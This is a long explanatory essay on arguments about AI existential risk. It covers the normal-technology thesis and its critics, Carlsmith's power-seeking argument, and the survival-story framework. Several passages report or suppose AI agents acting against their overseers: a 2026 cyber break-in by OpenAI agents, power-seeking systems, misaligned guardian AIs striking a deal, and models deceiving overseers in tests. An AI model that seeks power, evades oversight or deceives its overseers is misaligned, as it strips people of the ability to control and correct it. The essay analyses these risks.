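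The answer also depends on how the AI model is deployed. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the trained model, which produces outputs, from the deployed system around it, which includes memory, tools, passwords and a program that carries out the steps the model proposes. The same model might answer questions in one product and run a company's servers in another. If it only has permission to read a database, it cannot alter the records directly, but it could still mislead a person who can. Developers can therefore move a system along the scale by changing its permissions, without retraining the model.

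Sienicki and Sienicki also think it is hard to argue that AI is fundamentally unlike every earlier technology. Automated planning, learning from feedback and the copying of software all have long histories. They see something new in how readily a general-purpose model connects these functions across many tasks, and in how easily developers can attach the result to tools and organisations. Researchers who regard AI as a normal technology stress the same continuity. But a difference of degree can still call for different precautions. If a system chooses few of its own actions, people can control most of the danger by controlling its users. As it chooses more of them and gets better at avoiding interference, safety depends increasingly on its goals and on whether people can still stop it. A system that hides its failures also gives people fewer chances to learn from mistakes.

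## The case against treating AI as a separate kind of risk

Some critics accept that AI systems choose some of their own actions but still see no reason to treat AI as a separate kind of risk. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect institutions to keep those choices within bounds, much as they have with earlier machines. The scientist Michael Nielsen worries more that AI could help people discover dangerous knowledge, even if it obeys every order. A simpler view, common in the press, is that the real danger comes from people rather than from AI.

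### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think doing so requires no drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They expect AI's largest effects to take decades. This is their median expectation, and they give no probabilities.

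Their timescale is based on a distinction between invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention produces new methods, innovation turns methods into products, and diffusion is the process by which people and organisations adopt the products and change how they work. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan illustrates the three stages with language models, a code editor that uses one, and individuals who make simple apps with such tools.

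Different constraints limit the speed of each stage. The program AlphaZero could learn chess within hours by playing against itself, because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers could put each improved version on real roads only as fast as safety allowed. Hospitals also have reason to adopt AI slowly. A tool for predicting sepsis from the software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its accuracy in testing came partly from cases that doctors had already recognised. Even where safety matters less, organisations change slowly. Electric dynamos did little for measured productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings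 around production lines.

Slow adoption matters for existential risk because it gives people time to notice failures. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that a system will have to work reliably on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with more important ones. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible stole them instead, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

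Both they and the people they disagree with accept that growing capability could give AI systems power, and that this power could lead to a loss of control. Once AI is capable enough to be dangerous, the chance of losing control in this way is

P(loss of control) = P(AI gains dangerous power) × P(people lose control | AI gains dangerous power)

People who expect superintelligence doubt that anyone could keep the first factor low, so they try to lower the second through alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor concentrate on keeping the first low, and they propose audits, monitoring, automatic cut-outs and least privilege, a computer security rule that gives a program only the access its task requires. Their confidence depends partly on their claim that power matters rather than intelligence, and that people working with AI will keep up with AI working alone.

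Halving either factor would halve the product, so the formula gives no reason to work on only one of them. The factors are also connected, because a misaligned system that can plan might work around the limits on its access.

### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses. The underlying disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. In 2025, the project's forecasters expected this process to begin within two to ten years and to produce systems for which Narayanan and Kapoor's proposed limits would no longer matter.

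They first dispute the claim that AI spreads slowly. They think the boldest adopters set the pace, and that hospitals are among the most cautious. They know of no good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but they cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions having decided to adopt it. Another study found that use of AI among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor cite figures that suggest more limited use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this came to only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours and raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Dividing the productivity gain by the share of hours implies that people were about 25% more productive while using AI, so the overall gain was small because they used it for so few hours.

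Both sets of figures can be right, because a survey of users counts a doctor who consults ChatGPT once a month as a user. The AI Futures Project objects that hours are a poor measure of importance, since an official could base a national tariff policy on a single conversation with a chatbot. Its scenario also depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. The adoption of hospital software is weak evidence of how quickly an AI company will let its own models do research, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis.

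On speed limits, the forecasters point out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. On their view, self-driving cars took two decades because of how much data AI needed, which could change, rather than because of anything about driving. This is a good answer for skills that some people learn quickly, but it is less convincing for clinical trials, where even a brilliant researcher has to wait to see whether the patients recover. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the automation of AI research to increase gradually, without a single breakthrough. The forecasters agree, but note that continuous progress can still be extremely fast.

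The third dispute is over superintelligence, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider incoherent as people usually imagine it. The AI Futures Project responds that intelligence is like size. It may be unclear whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is. The group also sees no reason why the limit of ability in any field should be exactly the human level.

They value control methods as a way to gain time while AI is still close to human ability. Against a much more capable system, they think, ordinary computer security would be the wrong model and espionage a better one. A company doesn't have to consider whether its spam filter is deliberately working against it, but an intelligence agency has to consider that its own officers may work for the enemy, however secure its network is. The comparison omits that AI developers can examine a model's internal workings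 and run it through thousands of staged situations, which no agency can do with an officer. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore treat deception by AI as an engineering problem. How much this advantage helps depends on how well developers can interpret what they find.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They contrast it with nuclear war, where more observation is unlikely to settle the probability. The AI Futures Project replies that nuclear forecasts also rest on judgement. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. The project also points to early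 March 2020, when some commentators discounted a Covid pandemic because predicting one still required unproven assumptions. The asteroid is also a poor argument for delay, since astronomers did not ignore it when the odds were 2%.

The last thesis is that planning for whatever follows the advanced AI of the next few decades is premature. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could not usefully have planned for electricity. The forecasters answer that a danger 50 or 100 years away would still affect people's children, and that earlier generations could have slowed antibiotic resistance by prescribing less. They still describe Narayanan and Kapoor as about 75% allies. Both groups support transparency rules, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation.

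### Adoption and autonomy in 2026

A year after the essay, the economy looked much as Narayanan and Kapoor had expected. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) discussed their thesis in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, and they replied in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. By their account, Thompson accepted that AI was affecting work slowly, because growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed easy to automate. These facts count against predictions of immediate mass unemployment, but they do little to settle the disagreement between Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI Futures Project, which did not expect self-improvement to begin before 2027.

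National averages are also a poor measure of how much freedom developers give to agents. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists the increasing deployment and capability of autonomous agents among the past year's key changes in AI risk. AI companies have given their agents the most freedom. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 involved hundreds of OpenAI agents. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) reports that observers described it as the first real case of a long-feared loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected testing to catch unreliable systems before anyone gave them important work, but in this case the harm happened during testing.

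Kapoor and Narayanan have since revised their position. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they gave too little attention to dangers during development and evaluation, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI could improve in a particular field such as cybersecurity. The admission about precautions is the most damaging, because their original case relied on companies controlling AI for commercial reasons. They had argued that poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth using. That incentive is weaker for agents in a company's own tests, which no customer is paying for. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI before he resigned, called the company's approach reactive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety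 culture is broken*.

Kapoor and Narayanan think other parts of their view have held up, including their prediction of continuity, meaning that warning signs would appear while AI was still too weak to do great harm. In the summer's incidents, the agents were bad at hiding what they were doing and far from causing serious harm, and the public reacted fiercely. This is evidence that some warnings come early, but it cannot show that all of them do, because people hear only about the agents that were caught.

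Self-improvement is now the main point on which the two sides could test their disagreement. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework is correct unless some discontinuity intervenes, and gave recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. He denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everybody out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will measure progress towards self-improvement, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. In their first trials of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers AI agents produced. They also report rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to check. Much AI research has checkable results, such as whether a training change improves a model's score, so self-improvement might advance far before agents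 could write a good paper. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the trials with better models.

### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from failures and recover from them. They prefer this to nonproliferation, their term for attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In the May 2026 essay, they call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harms, restricts people who are not directly responsible, or bypasses the normal process of government.

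Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restricting access to AI is impractical because it has no equivalent of enriched uranium for governments to control. The techniques are widely known, and open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions would delay the spread of AI only briefly unless governments kept tightening them. Relying on a few models would also be dangerous. In the 2000s computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows, and a flaw in one dominant AI model could likewise affect everything built on it. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have governments pay for better defences in hospitals, schools and power grids, and screen orders for synthetic DNA.

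They concede that some of these measures could backfire. Wide access to powerful models helps defenders if AI is a normal technology, but it would make a superintelligence harder to contain. The AI Futures Project adds that defensive AI does not help if it is misaligned too. In the project's scenario, American and Chinese systems that are supposed to guard against each other make a deal. The project's forecasters do not want governments to ban open models while leaving the large companies alone, because they expect those companies to reach dangerous capabilities first.

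Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If either prediction failed, that would count against their view, as would rapid adoption of AI in high-stakes work or a disaster without smaller warnings beforehand. The AI Futures Project's view would be harder to defend if AI took over more and more of AI research and progress did not speed up.

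### Dangerous knowledge and obedient AI

Slow adoption offers little protection against attackers, who, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, do not have to reorganise a company before using a new tool. Nielsen (2024) starts from this kind of danger in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, asking whether science will ever discover a "recipe for ruin", a simple and cheap procedure with which a small group of ordinary education and means could do catastrophic damage to humanity. Examples would include instructions for a home-made antimatter bomb or an easy way to start a deadly pandemic.

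This resembles the "easy nukes" in Bostrom's urn, but Nielsen is mainly interested in how superintelligence would affect the rate of discovery. Deeper understanding of nature tends to give small groups more power, for good and ill. Nobody knows of a recipe for ruin today, though Nielsen thinks one will probably be found if discovery continues under existing institutions. A superintelligence would make that happen sooner by speeding up science. If superintelligence were not near, he would probably leave the problem to future generations, because people have coped surprisingly well with dangerous inventions so far.

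Solving alignment would therefore not remove the existential risk from AI. A system that does what its user intends would also do what a doomsday cult intends. Developers can train models to refuse such requests, but Narayanan and Kapoor explain that refusals are unreliable because a model writing a persuasive email, for example, usually lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud. Even a system that refused every malicious user might discover a recipe for ruin while helping an honest one, just as scientists who were only trying to control pests created the lethal mousepox virus.

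Suppose, for illustration, that AI carries a 4% risk of catastrophe from systems that defy people and a 2% risk from systems that obey them. Perfect alignment would reduce the total from 6% to 2%. If developers then gave many more people access to powerful systems because alignment had succeeded, and this tripled the risk from obedient AI, the total would return to 6%.

Nielsen goes further, arguing that it matters little whether a superintelligence has an operator or operates itself, because the basic issue is how much power it confers. But the two cases need different remedies, since removing the operator would stop a system that only follows orders but not one that operates itself. A published recipe for ruin is a third case, because it would remain dangerous even after everyone switched off the AI that found it.

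One objection is that science is held back by the need for experiments, some of them slow, rather than by a lack of intelligence. Nielsen agrees that such bottlenecks exist, but expects superintelligence to remove many of them before it runs into new ones. Another objection is that knowing how to make a weapon is not enough to produce one. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers repurposed an AI system for designing medicines and generated thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. An attacker would still have to make one of them. Kapoor and Narayanan stress that biological attacks likewise require materials, special equipment and practical skill, all of which give defenders chances to intervene.

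Nielsen himself says that whether something is a recipe for ruin depends on circumstances. A pathogen that devastates one population may do nothing to another that is already immune, and long-range missiles would have been less threatening if an effective shield had come first. He worries most about "dominant" recipes, which would be extremely hard to defend against in any circumstances, and he thinks self-replicating machines could plausibly be one. The only protection against a dominant recipe would be to prevent its discovery, which would require holding back whole branches of science.

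Nielsen's case is hard to check, for reasons he gives himself. If a person can describe a route to disaster, discovering it does not take superhuman intelligence. A convincing warning may lead people to prevent the disaster, and anyone who worked out the details would hesitate to publish them. These reasons explain why a true warning might lack detail, but someone could use them equally well to defend a false one. Nielsen admits that it is reasonable to ask for specifics like those Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein gave President Roosevelt when they warned him about nuclear weapons. His argument would be much weaker if dangerous procedures continued to require rare materials as science advanced, or if defenders regularly used AI to fix weaknesses before attackers could exploit them.

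### Human frailty

One argument against treating AI as a separate kind of risk is that the real problem is people, such as those in doomsday cults and careless laboratories. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Argument from Human Frailty. It is one of three popular arguments that they restate as explicit premises and conclusions, because sceptics had mostly made them in interviews and opinion pieces and scholars had seldom examined them. Another of the three holds that people will have many chances to intervene before a catastrophe. One can state the argument from frailty with two premises. The first is that AI causes disasters only through human failings, and the second is that if a danger arises only through human failings, its source is people and not the machine. The argument concludes that AI is not a separate source of existential risk.

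Whether the first premise is true depends on what counts as a failing. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish two routes to extinction: accidents and misuse, and AI that pursues goals contrary to human interests. Malice, greed and negligence explain much of the first route. On the second, well-meaning, careful developers might still fail to specify what they want, as in Wiener's example of the bottle factory. If "failings" means only vices, the premise is false, because catastrophe could happen without any. If it also includes the limits of human foresight, the premise may well be true, but the conclusion does not follow, because laws that can deter negligence cannot make people foresee what a system more capable than themselves will do.

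The argument is more persuasive about responsibility. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), written after the attack on Hugging Face, objects to the word "rogue" in official inquiries. It warns that investigators who concentrate on how the models behaved, and neglect what managers decided, may end up arguing the company's case. In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, similarly says that people are mistaking a badly designed reward for autonomy, and that the system was carrying out its assigned task with the access it had been given.

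Both are right that a company chose the task, the reward and the safeguards, but the agents' own choices still matter. If a zoo leaves a cage open and a tiger escapes, the zoo is liable, but the people looking for the tiger still need to know how tigers behave. A badly designed reward can also lead a system to pursue something its developers did not intend, so Khlaaf's explanation is compatible with misalignment.

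Some critics add that talk of existential risk mainly benefits AI companies, by generating excitement and drawing attention away from harms such as biased algorithms. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that such talk caused the boom in AI investment, and consider the success of ChatGPT a simpler explanation. Even if companies did benefit, that would not show whether the risk is real.

People who blame human failings for the danger generally recommend holding companies responsible. Kapoor and Narayanan, who accept that control is technically difficult, also want companies to be liable for what their agents do. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful if it expects to survive its mistakes and face a court. It is a weaker safeguard against an existential catastrophe, because there may be no courts afterward. The best evidence against the view that human failings are the source of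 the danger would be a serious incident at a company that had taken every known precaution. The Hugging Face attack was not such an incident, since Kapoor and Narayanan think known control methods would have prevented it. They doubt that control will be enough for more capable agents unless developers invest in better methods.

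## The argument for AI existential risk, premise by premise

The argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe depends partly on whether developers can keep control of more capable agents. Philosophers have stated the argument in two forms, one with two premises and one with six. In both, the conclusion follows if all the premises are true. People disagree about how probable the premises are and how far to trust the result of multiplying those probabilities.

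### The two-premise argument

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss an argument with two premises. The first is that AI systems will keep improving until they are extremely powerful. The second is that if they become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

The three philosophers use "extremely powerful" to mean having whatever capabilities are needed to threaten humanity's survival. A superintelligence might qualify, but so might millions of systems of roughly human ability that ran much of the economy and many weapons. "Destroy" covers extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It excludes a future in which AI governs the world but people still run their private lives, though others might well call that permanent disempowerment. The argument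 concerns the next few thousand years.

Few people would assert either premise as a certainty, so it helps to put probabilities in:

P(AI destroys humanity) = P(AI becomes extremely powerful) × P(it destroys humanity | it becomes extremely powerful)

If the first probability were 50% and the second 10%, the result would be 5%. The argument does not specify who chooses the destruction. Cappelen and colleagues have in mind both terrorists who use powerful AI and AI that pursues its own goals, so their argument is broader than the claim that a system's own choices could cause a catastrophe.

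The second premise also combines several claims in one conditional. Powerful AI would have to do something that destroys humanity, which normally requires a reason and an opportunity, and people would have to fail to stop it. Joe Carlsmith's version separates these steps and covers only AI that seeks power in ways its makers did not intend.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Carlsmith released in April 2021, concerns catastrophes before 2070, a date he chose because many of his readers, or their children, would live to see whether he was right. It focuses on advanced AI systems that also understand reasonably well what they could do if they gained power over people.

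The table gives his six premises in simpler words, with his credence (degree of belief) in each.

| Premise, by 2070 | Credence if all earlier premises are true | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
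| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The overall estimate is therefore about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes from power-seeking AI that do not fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but did not change the figures for the separate premises.

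His lowest credences are in the third and fifth premises. The third is a comparison, so it can be false even if alignment is difficult. He expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power. But developers only need one that behaves well in the circumstances it will actually meet, and he expects ordinary testing to expose many of the systems that would misbehave in them. On the fifth premise, he points out that a trillion dollars is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of disempowering everyone. He still gives it 40%, because a world that had already let AI do that much damage would be in serious trouble.

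The second premise might fail if collections of specialised programs could do most of the work without any of them planning strategically. The sixth might fail if the AI systems that took over went on to create a good future. Carlsmith says he has not thought very much about the sixth premise. He thinks it may eventually be right for humans to share power with AI, but he wants people to choose that deliberately rather than have it forced on them.

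### Why the probabilities are conditional

Each of Carlsmith's credences assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so multiplying them gives the probability that all the premises hold. His 40% for the fifth premise is the probability that AI disempowers humanity if misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. He gives that condition a probability of 13.5%, so his overall probability of disempowerment by this route by 2070 is 5.4%.

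It is easy to estimate a premise's probability without assuming that the earlier premises are true. If someone agrees with Carlsmith about everything else but gives the fifth premise 5% because they are thinking of the world as it is today, the product falls to about 0.6%, an eighth of his figure. Yet the two may not disagree about anything. The 5% already reflects the low probability of the earlier premises, so the calculation counts it twice.

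With each premise, it gets harder to imagine a world in which all the earlier ones are true. By the fifth, the reader has to picture affordable planning machines, strong commercial pressure to use them, a persistent alignment problem and a series of costly failures. A person who learned that all of this had happened would probably also change their mind about how competent governments and companies are. Carlsmith says that such changes of mind are hard to imagine, and that this is one of the main hazards of his method.

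### Whether many steps make the risk look too small

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from AI, thinks Carlsmith's estimate is much too low and blames the method for part of the error. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he describes what critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. People who want to seem reasonable avoid extreme probabilities, so they tend to give each step something near 50%. With n steps, the answer then drifts towards

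(1/2)^n

whatever the subject. Three steps give 12.5% and six give about 1.6%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspects that it reflects the number of steps more than the evidence.

Carlsmith had anticipated this and added a version with only three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. These also multiply to about 5%. This is only weak evidence that the number of steps didn't distort his estimate, since he already had the longer argument in mind and had tried to make his figures consistent. Soares's own figures for the three premises are 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. With six premises, he got 69%. The drop of eight percentage points is consistent with his criticism, but it is small compared with the gap between him and Carlsmith, most of which comes from their different beliefs about AI.

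Soares also proposes breaking survival, instead of catastrophe, into conditions that must all hold. Suppose that to survive, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. A cautious person might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves only a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares does not endorse these numbers but uses them to show how much the estimate depends on which outcome is assumed to require every condition.

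Carlsmith replies that humanity might survive even if not all three conditions hold. If people had a 50% chance of surviving whenever at least one condition was missing, their total chance of survival would be 22.5% + 77.5% × 50%, or about 61% rather than 22.5%. His own calculation has a corresponding gap, because AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of his premises were false. For example, a company might deploy a dangerous system by mistake even if nobody found deploying it attractive. He allows one or two percentage points for such cases, which amounts to assuming a 1 or 2% chance of catastrophe if at least one premise is false.

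He also defends splitting arguments up, writing in a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things have to be true. For example, someone might predict that on the next New Year's Day you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. That prediction requires several unlikely events, so it would be a mistake to judge it in one go.

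The better test is whether the steps correspond to real uncertainties, and whether something that makes one step true also makes the others likely. Rapid progress might have this effect, by leaving developers less time to make systems safe and then governments less time to react. Carlsmith agrees he may have underestimated such links, as Soares argues, especially between the fourth and fifth premises. Soares thinks an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would probably be able to kill everyone soon afterwards.

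Engineers use fault trees to analyse failures that can happen in several ways. A fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards, multiplying probabilities where several things must all go wrong and combining them where any one would be enough. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites work that applies this method to AI and notes that people often misread arguments about catastrophic AI risk as describing a single chain of events. If there were two independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Showing that one route was impossible would still leave a 5% risk.

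In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland gives another reason to suspect that the risk is underestimated. He thinks Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask whether some particular AI system will disempower humanity, when they should ask whether the world will reach a state in which no developer anywhere deploys such a system. He compares this with board games, where players aim for a position from which they are confident of winning. Carlsmith accepts that the world must reach such a state, but thinks that estimating the chance of a really good future would involve too many other factors, including misuse and risks unrelated to AI.

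### Whether each step is inflated

One can also argue that Carlsmith's figures are too high. People often find a detailed story more convincing than a vague one, even though each added detail can only make it less probable. Someone who has followed the story through four premises may find the fifth a natural continuation and assign it too high a probability. Carlsmith himself says the whole picture feels like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future are usually wrong. He also mostly discusses the subject with friends and colleagues who already worry about it. He tried to allow for both problems in his figures, but says that this is difficult.

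The two charges are compatible, since the same person can overrate some steps and miss the connections between others. Small errors also compound if they all go in the same direction. If Carlsmith's first five credences are each ten percentage points too high, the right answer is about 1.8%, and if they are each ten points too low, it is about 12%. Few people could say with confidence whether their credence in such a premise should be 40% or 50%. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures, he got results from about 1% to about 40%, and he reports that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

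If the probability of only one premise changes, the total changes in proportion, so setting any premise to zero makes the total zero. A reader who is now sure that the systems in the first premise will exist by 2070 can replace Carlsmith's 65% with 100%, which raises the total from 5.1% to 7.9%. Certainty about the sixth premise alone would raise it only to 5.4%. The third and fifth premises have the lowest probabilities, at 40% each, so evidence about alignment and the chances of correcting failures could raise the total the most. Changing either premise to 80% would double the total.

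The third and fifth premises account for most of the difference between Lifland's estimate and Carlsmith's. Lifland agrees with Carlsmith on the first and last premises, and gives the four in between 90%, 75%, 90% and 80%. His overall probability is 30%, almost six times Carlsmith's. His higher probabilities for the third and fifth premises together raise the estimate by a factor of 3.75, and those for the second and fourth by only about 1.6.

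### Four survival stories

Cappelen and colleagues use their two-premise argument to identify ways humanity could survive. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and they describe two main ways each could be false.

- **Technical plateau.** Scientific obstacles prevent AI from ever becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful.
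- **Alignment.** Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight.** Some of these systems do have destructive goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

A technical plateau would have to last to prevent the risk. A shortage of training data or a flaw in present methods might hold AI back for decades, but Cappelen and colleagues doubt it would for thousands of years, given the money and talent devoted to the field.

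A ban would have to cover the whole world, and each country or company would be tempted to continue while the others stopped. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is one of the likelier routes to a ban, just as the Hindenburg disaster ended the airship industry. Preventing an accident could therefore make a later catastrophe more likely. In one of their scenarios, a safety device stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible has happened, nobody bans further development, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the same device and destroys humanity. They suggest preparing to use any accident or near-accident to win support for a ban, but they do not recommend causing accidents or letting them happen.

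An AI can be aligned in this sense without sharing human values. One that cared only about obscure mathematics, for example, might leave people alone. But Cappelen and colleagues doubt that developers would be satisfied with indifferent machines. If one generation of AI flew off into space without hurting anybody, the companies would go back to building systems they could use.

Oversight can fail because a human supervisor misses a warning or a shutdown switch breaks. Small risks accumulate over thousands of years, and developers may use each improvement in safety as a reason to build more powerful systems.

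These objections depend heavily on the long period they cover. A treaty that lasted 80 years, or a system of oversight that worked for a century, would be a great success by historical standards, but Cappelen and colleagues would count it as a failure if it later broke down and humanity did not survive. A plateau, a ban and oversight would all be easier to sustain over the shorter period that Carlsmith considers. A risk estimate based on the survival stories should therefore be higher than one for the period up to 2070, even if its author is no more pessimistic.

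Cappelen and colleagues think their approach puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who have to explain how humanity will survive. The approach does make sceptics state their assumptions, but it adds no evidence. For the same period and definition of catastrophe, a consistent person should get the same probability of catastrophe whether they list steps to disaster or ways to survive. If they get 5% with the first method and 40% with the second, at least one of those figures is wrong.

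### How the four layers combine

Safety engineers compare overlapping precautions to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens only if the holes line up. In the same way, AI destroys humanity only if all four survival stories fail. If each has an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

The risk falls below 1% only if all four layers are considerably better. If each layer has the same chance f of failing, f⁴ must be less than 0.01, so f must be less than about 0.316. Each layer therefore has to work more than about 68% of the time.

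Cappelen and colleagues try several sets of figures. The middle columns give the chance that each story succeeds if the earlier ones have failed.

| View | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
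| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's estimate of each layer's chance of failing is nine times the strong optimist's. Over four layers, this makes the pessimist's estimate of the chance of destruction 9⁴, or 6,561, times the optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's figures as too confident and conclude that the chance of destruction is significant, "say at least 5%".

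They support this with a further calculation. If a plateau or a ban has at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, keeping the total risk under 5% requires believing that alignment or oversight would work at least 75% of the time. They regard this as a strong commitment, but it is less demanding than it looks, because two independent layers that each work half the time give a 75% chance that at least one works. The calculation does show that someone who is unsure about every layer cannot get the risk close to zero.

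These figures assume that the layers fail independently or, as in the table, that people have already allowed for any connection between them. In reality one cause could weaken several layers. Suppose there is an even chance that the world is badly governed. In a badly governed world each layer fails 80% of the time, and in a well-governed one each fails 20% of the time. Each layer still fails half the time on average, but the chance that all four fail is now

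½ × 0.8⁴ + ½ × 0.2⁴ ≈ 20.6%

This is more than three times the 6.25% for independent layers. Each failure is evidence that the world is badly governed, so the chance that the next layer fails rises from 50% to 68%, 76% and then 79%. A person who puts 50% in every column without accounting for this will underestimate the risk. The failure of one layer could also strengthen another, for example if an oversight failure caused an accident that led to a ban.

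Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that the relations between the layers make destruction more probable than it first seems to someone with no reason to favour one outcome over another. He also distinguishes risk, where the odds are known, as with a dice throw, from uncertainty, where they are not. Nobody knows the odds of a worldwide ban on AI research, so the precision of a figure such as 6.25% comes entirely from the inputs someone chose.

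### Criticisms of the survival stories

In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) argues that Cappelen and colleagues give no strong reason to doubt that powerful AI would leave humanity alone. They argue that companies will train AI workers to serve some people's interests over others', which will bring those systems into conflict with humans. Svarc answers that nation states also pursue long-term goals, favour their own citizens and often fight, but few people would infer from this alone that states will destroy humanity. Predicting that would require a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons in the hands of leaders with a certain psychology.

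Svarc raises a similar objection to instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but it does not follow that he should always want more. Svarc thinks the argument for catastrophe needs the much stronger claim that, for a wide range of plausible goals, seeking power would be the AI's best option overall even if this destroyed humanity. He adds that very capable systems might have many goals at once, including deferring to people or avoiding violence.

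Svarc also finds the evidence against present alignment methods thin. Cappelen and colleagues had criticised training on human ratings of a model's answers. One example in a study they cited is a model that asked a needless question before doing a simple calculation, and the researchers had designed many of the study's examples to go wrong. Cappelen and colleagues also cited a list of almost 100 failures compiled by the AI company DeepMind, but half of these predate the training method.

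Cappelen and colleagues reply that they wanted only to show that one should not be nearly certain alignment will succeed, and that they never claimed success was extremely unlikely. They also doubt the comparison with states, which keep the peace partly because each can hurt the others, whereas people may have no way to deter far more powerful AI. As newer evidence, they cite tests in which leading models deceived their overseers.

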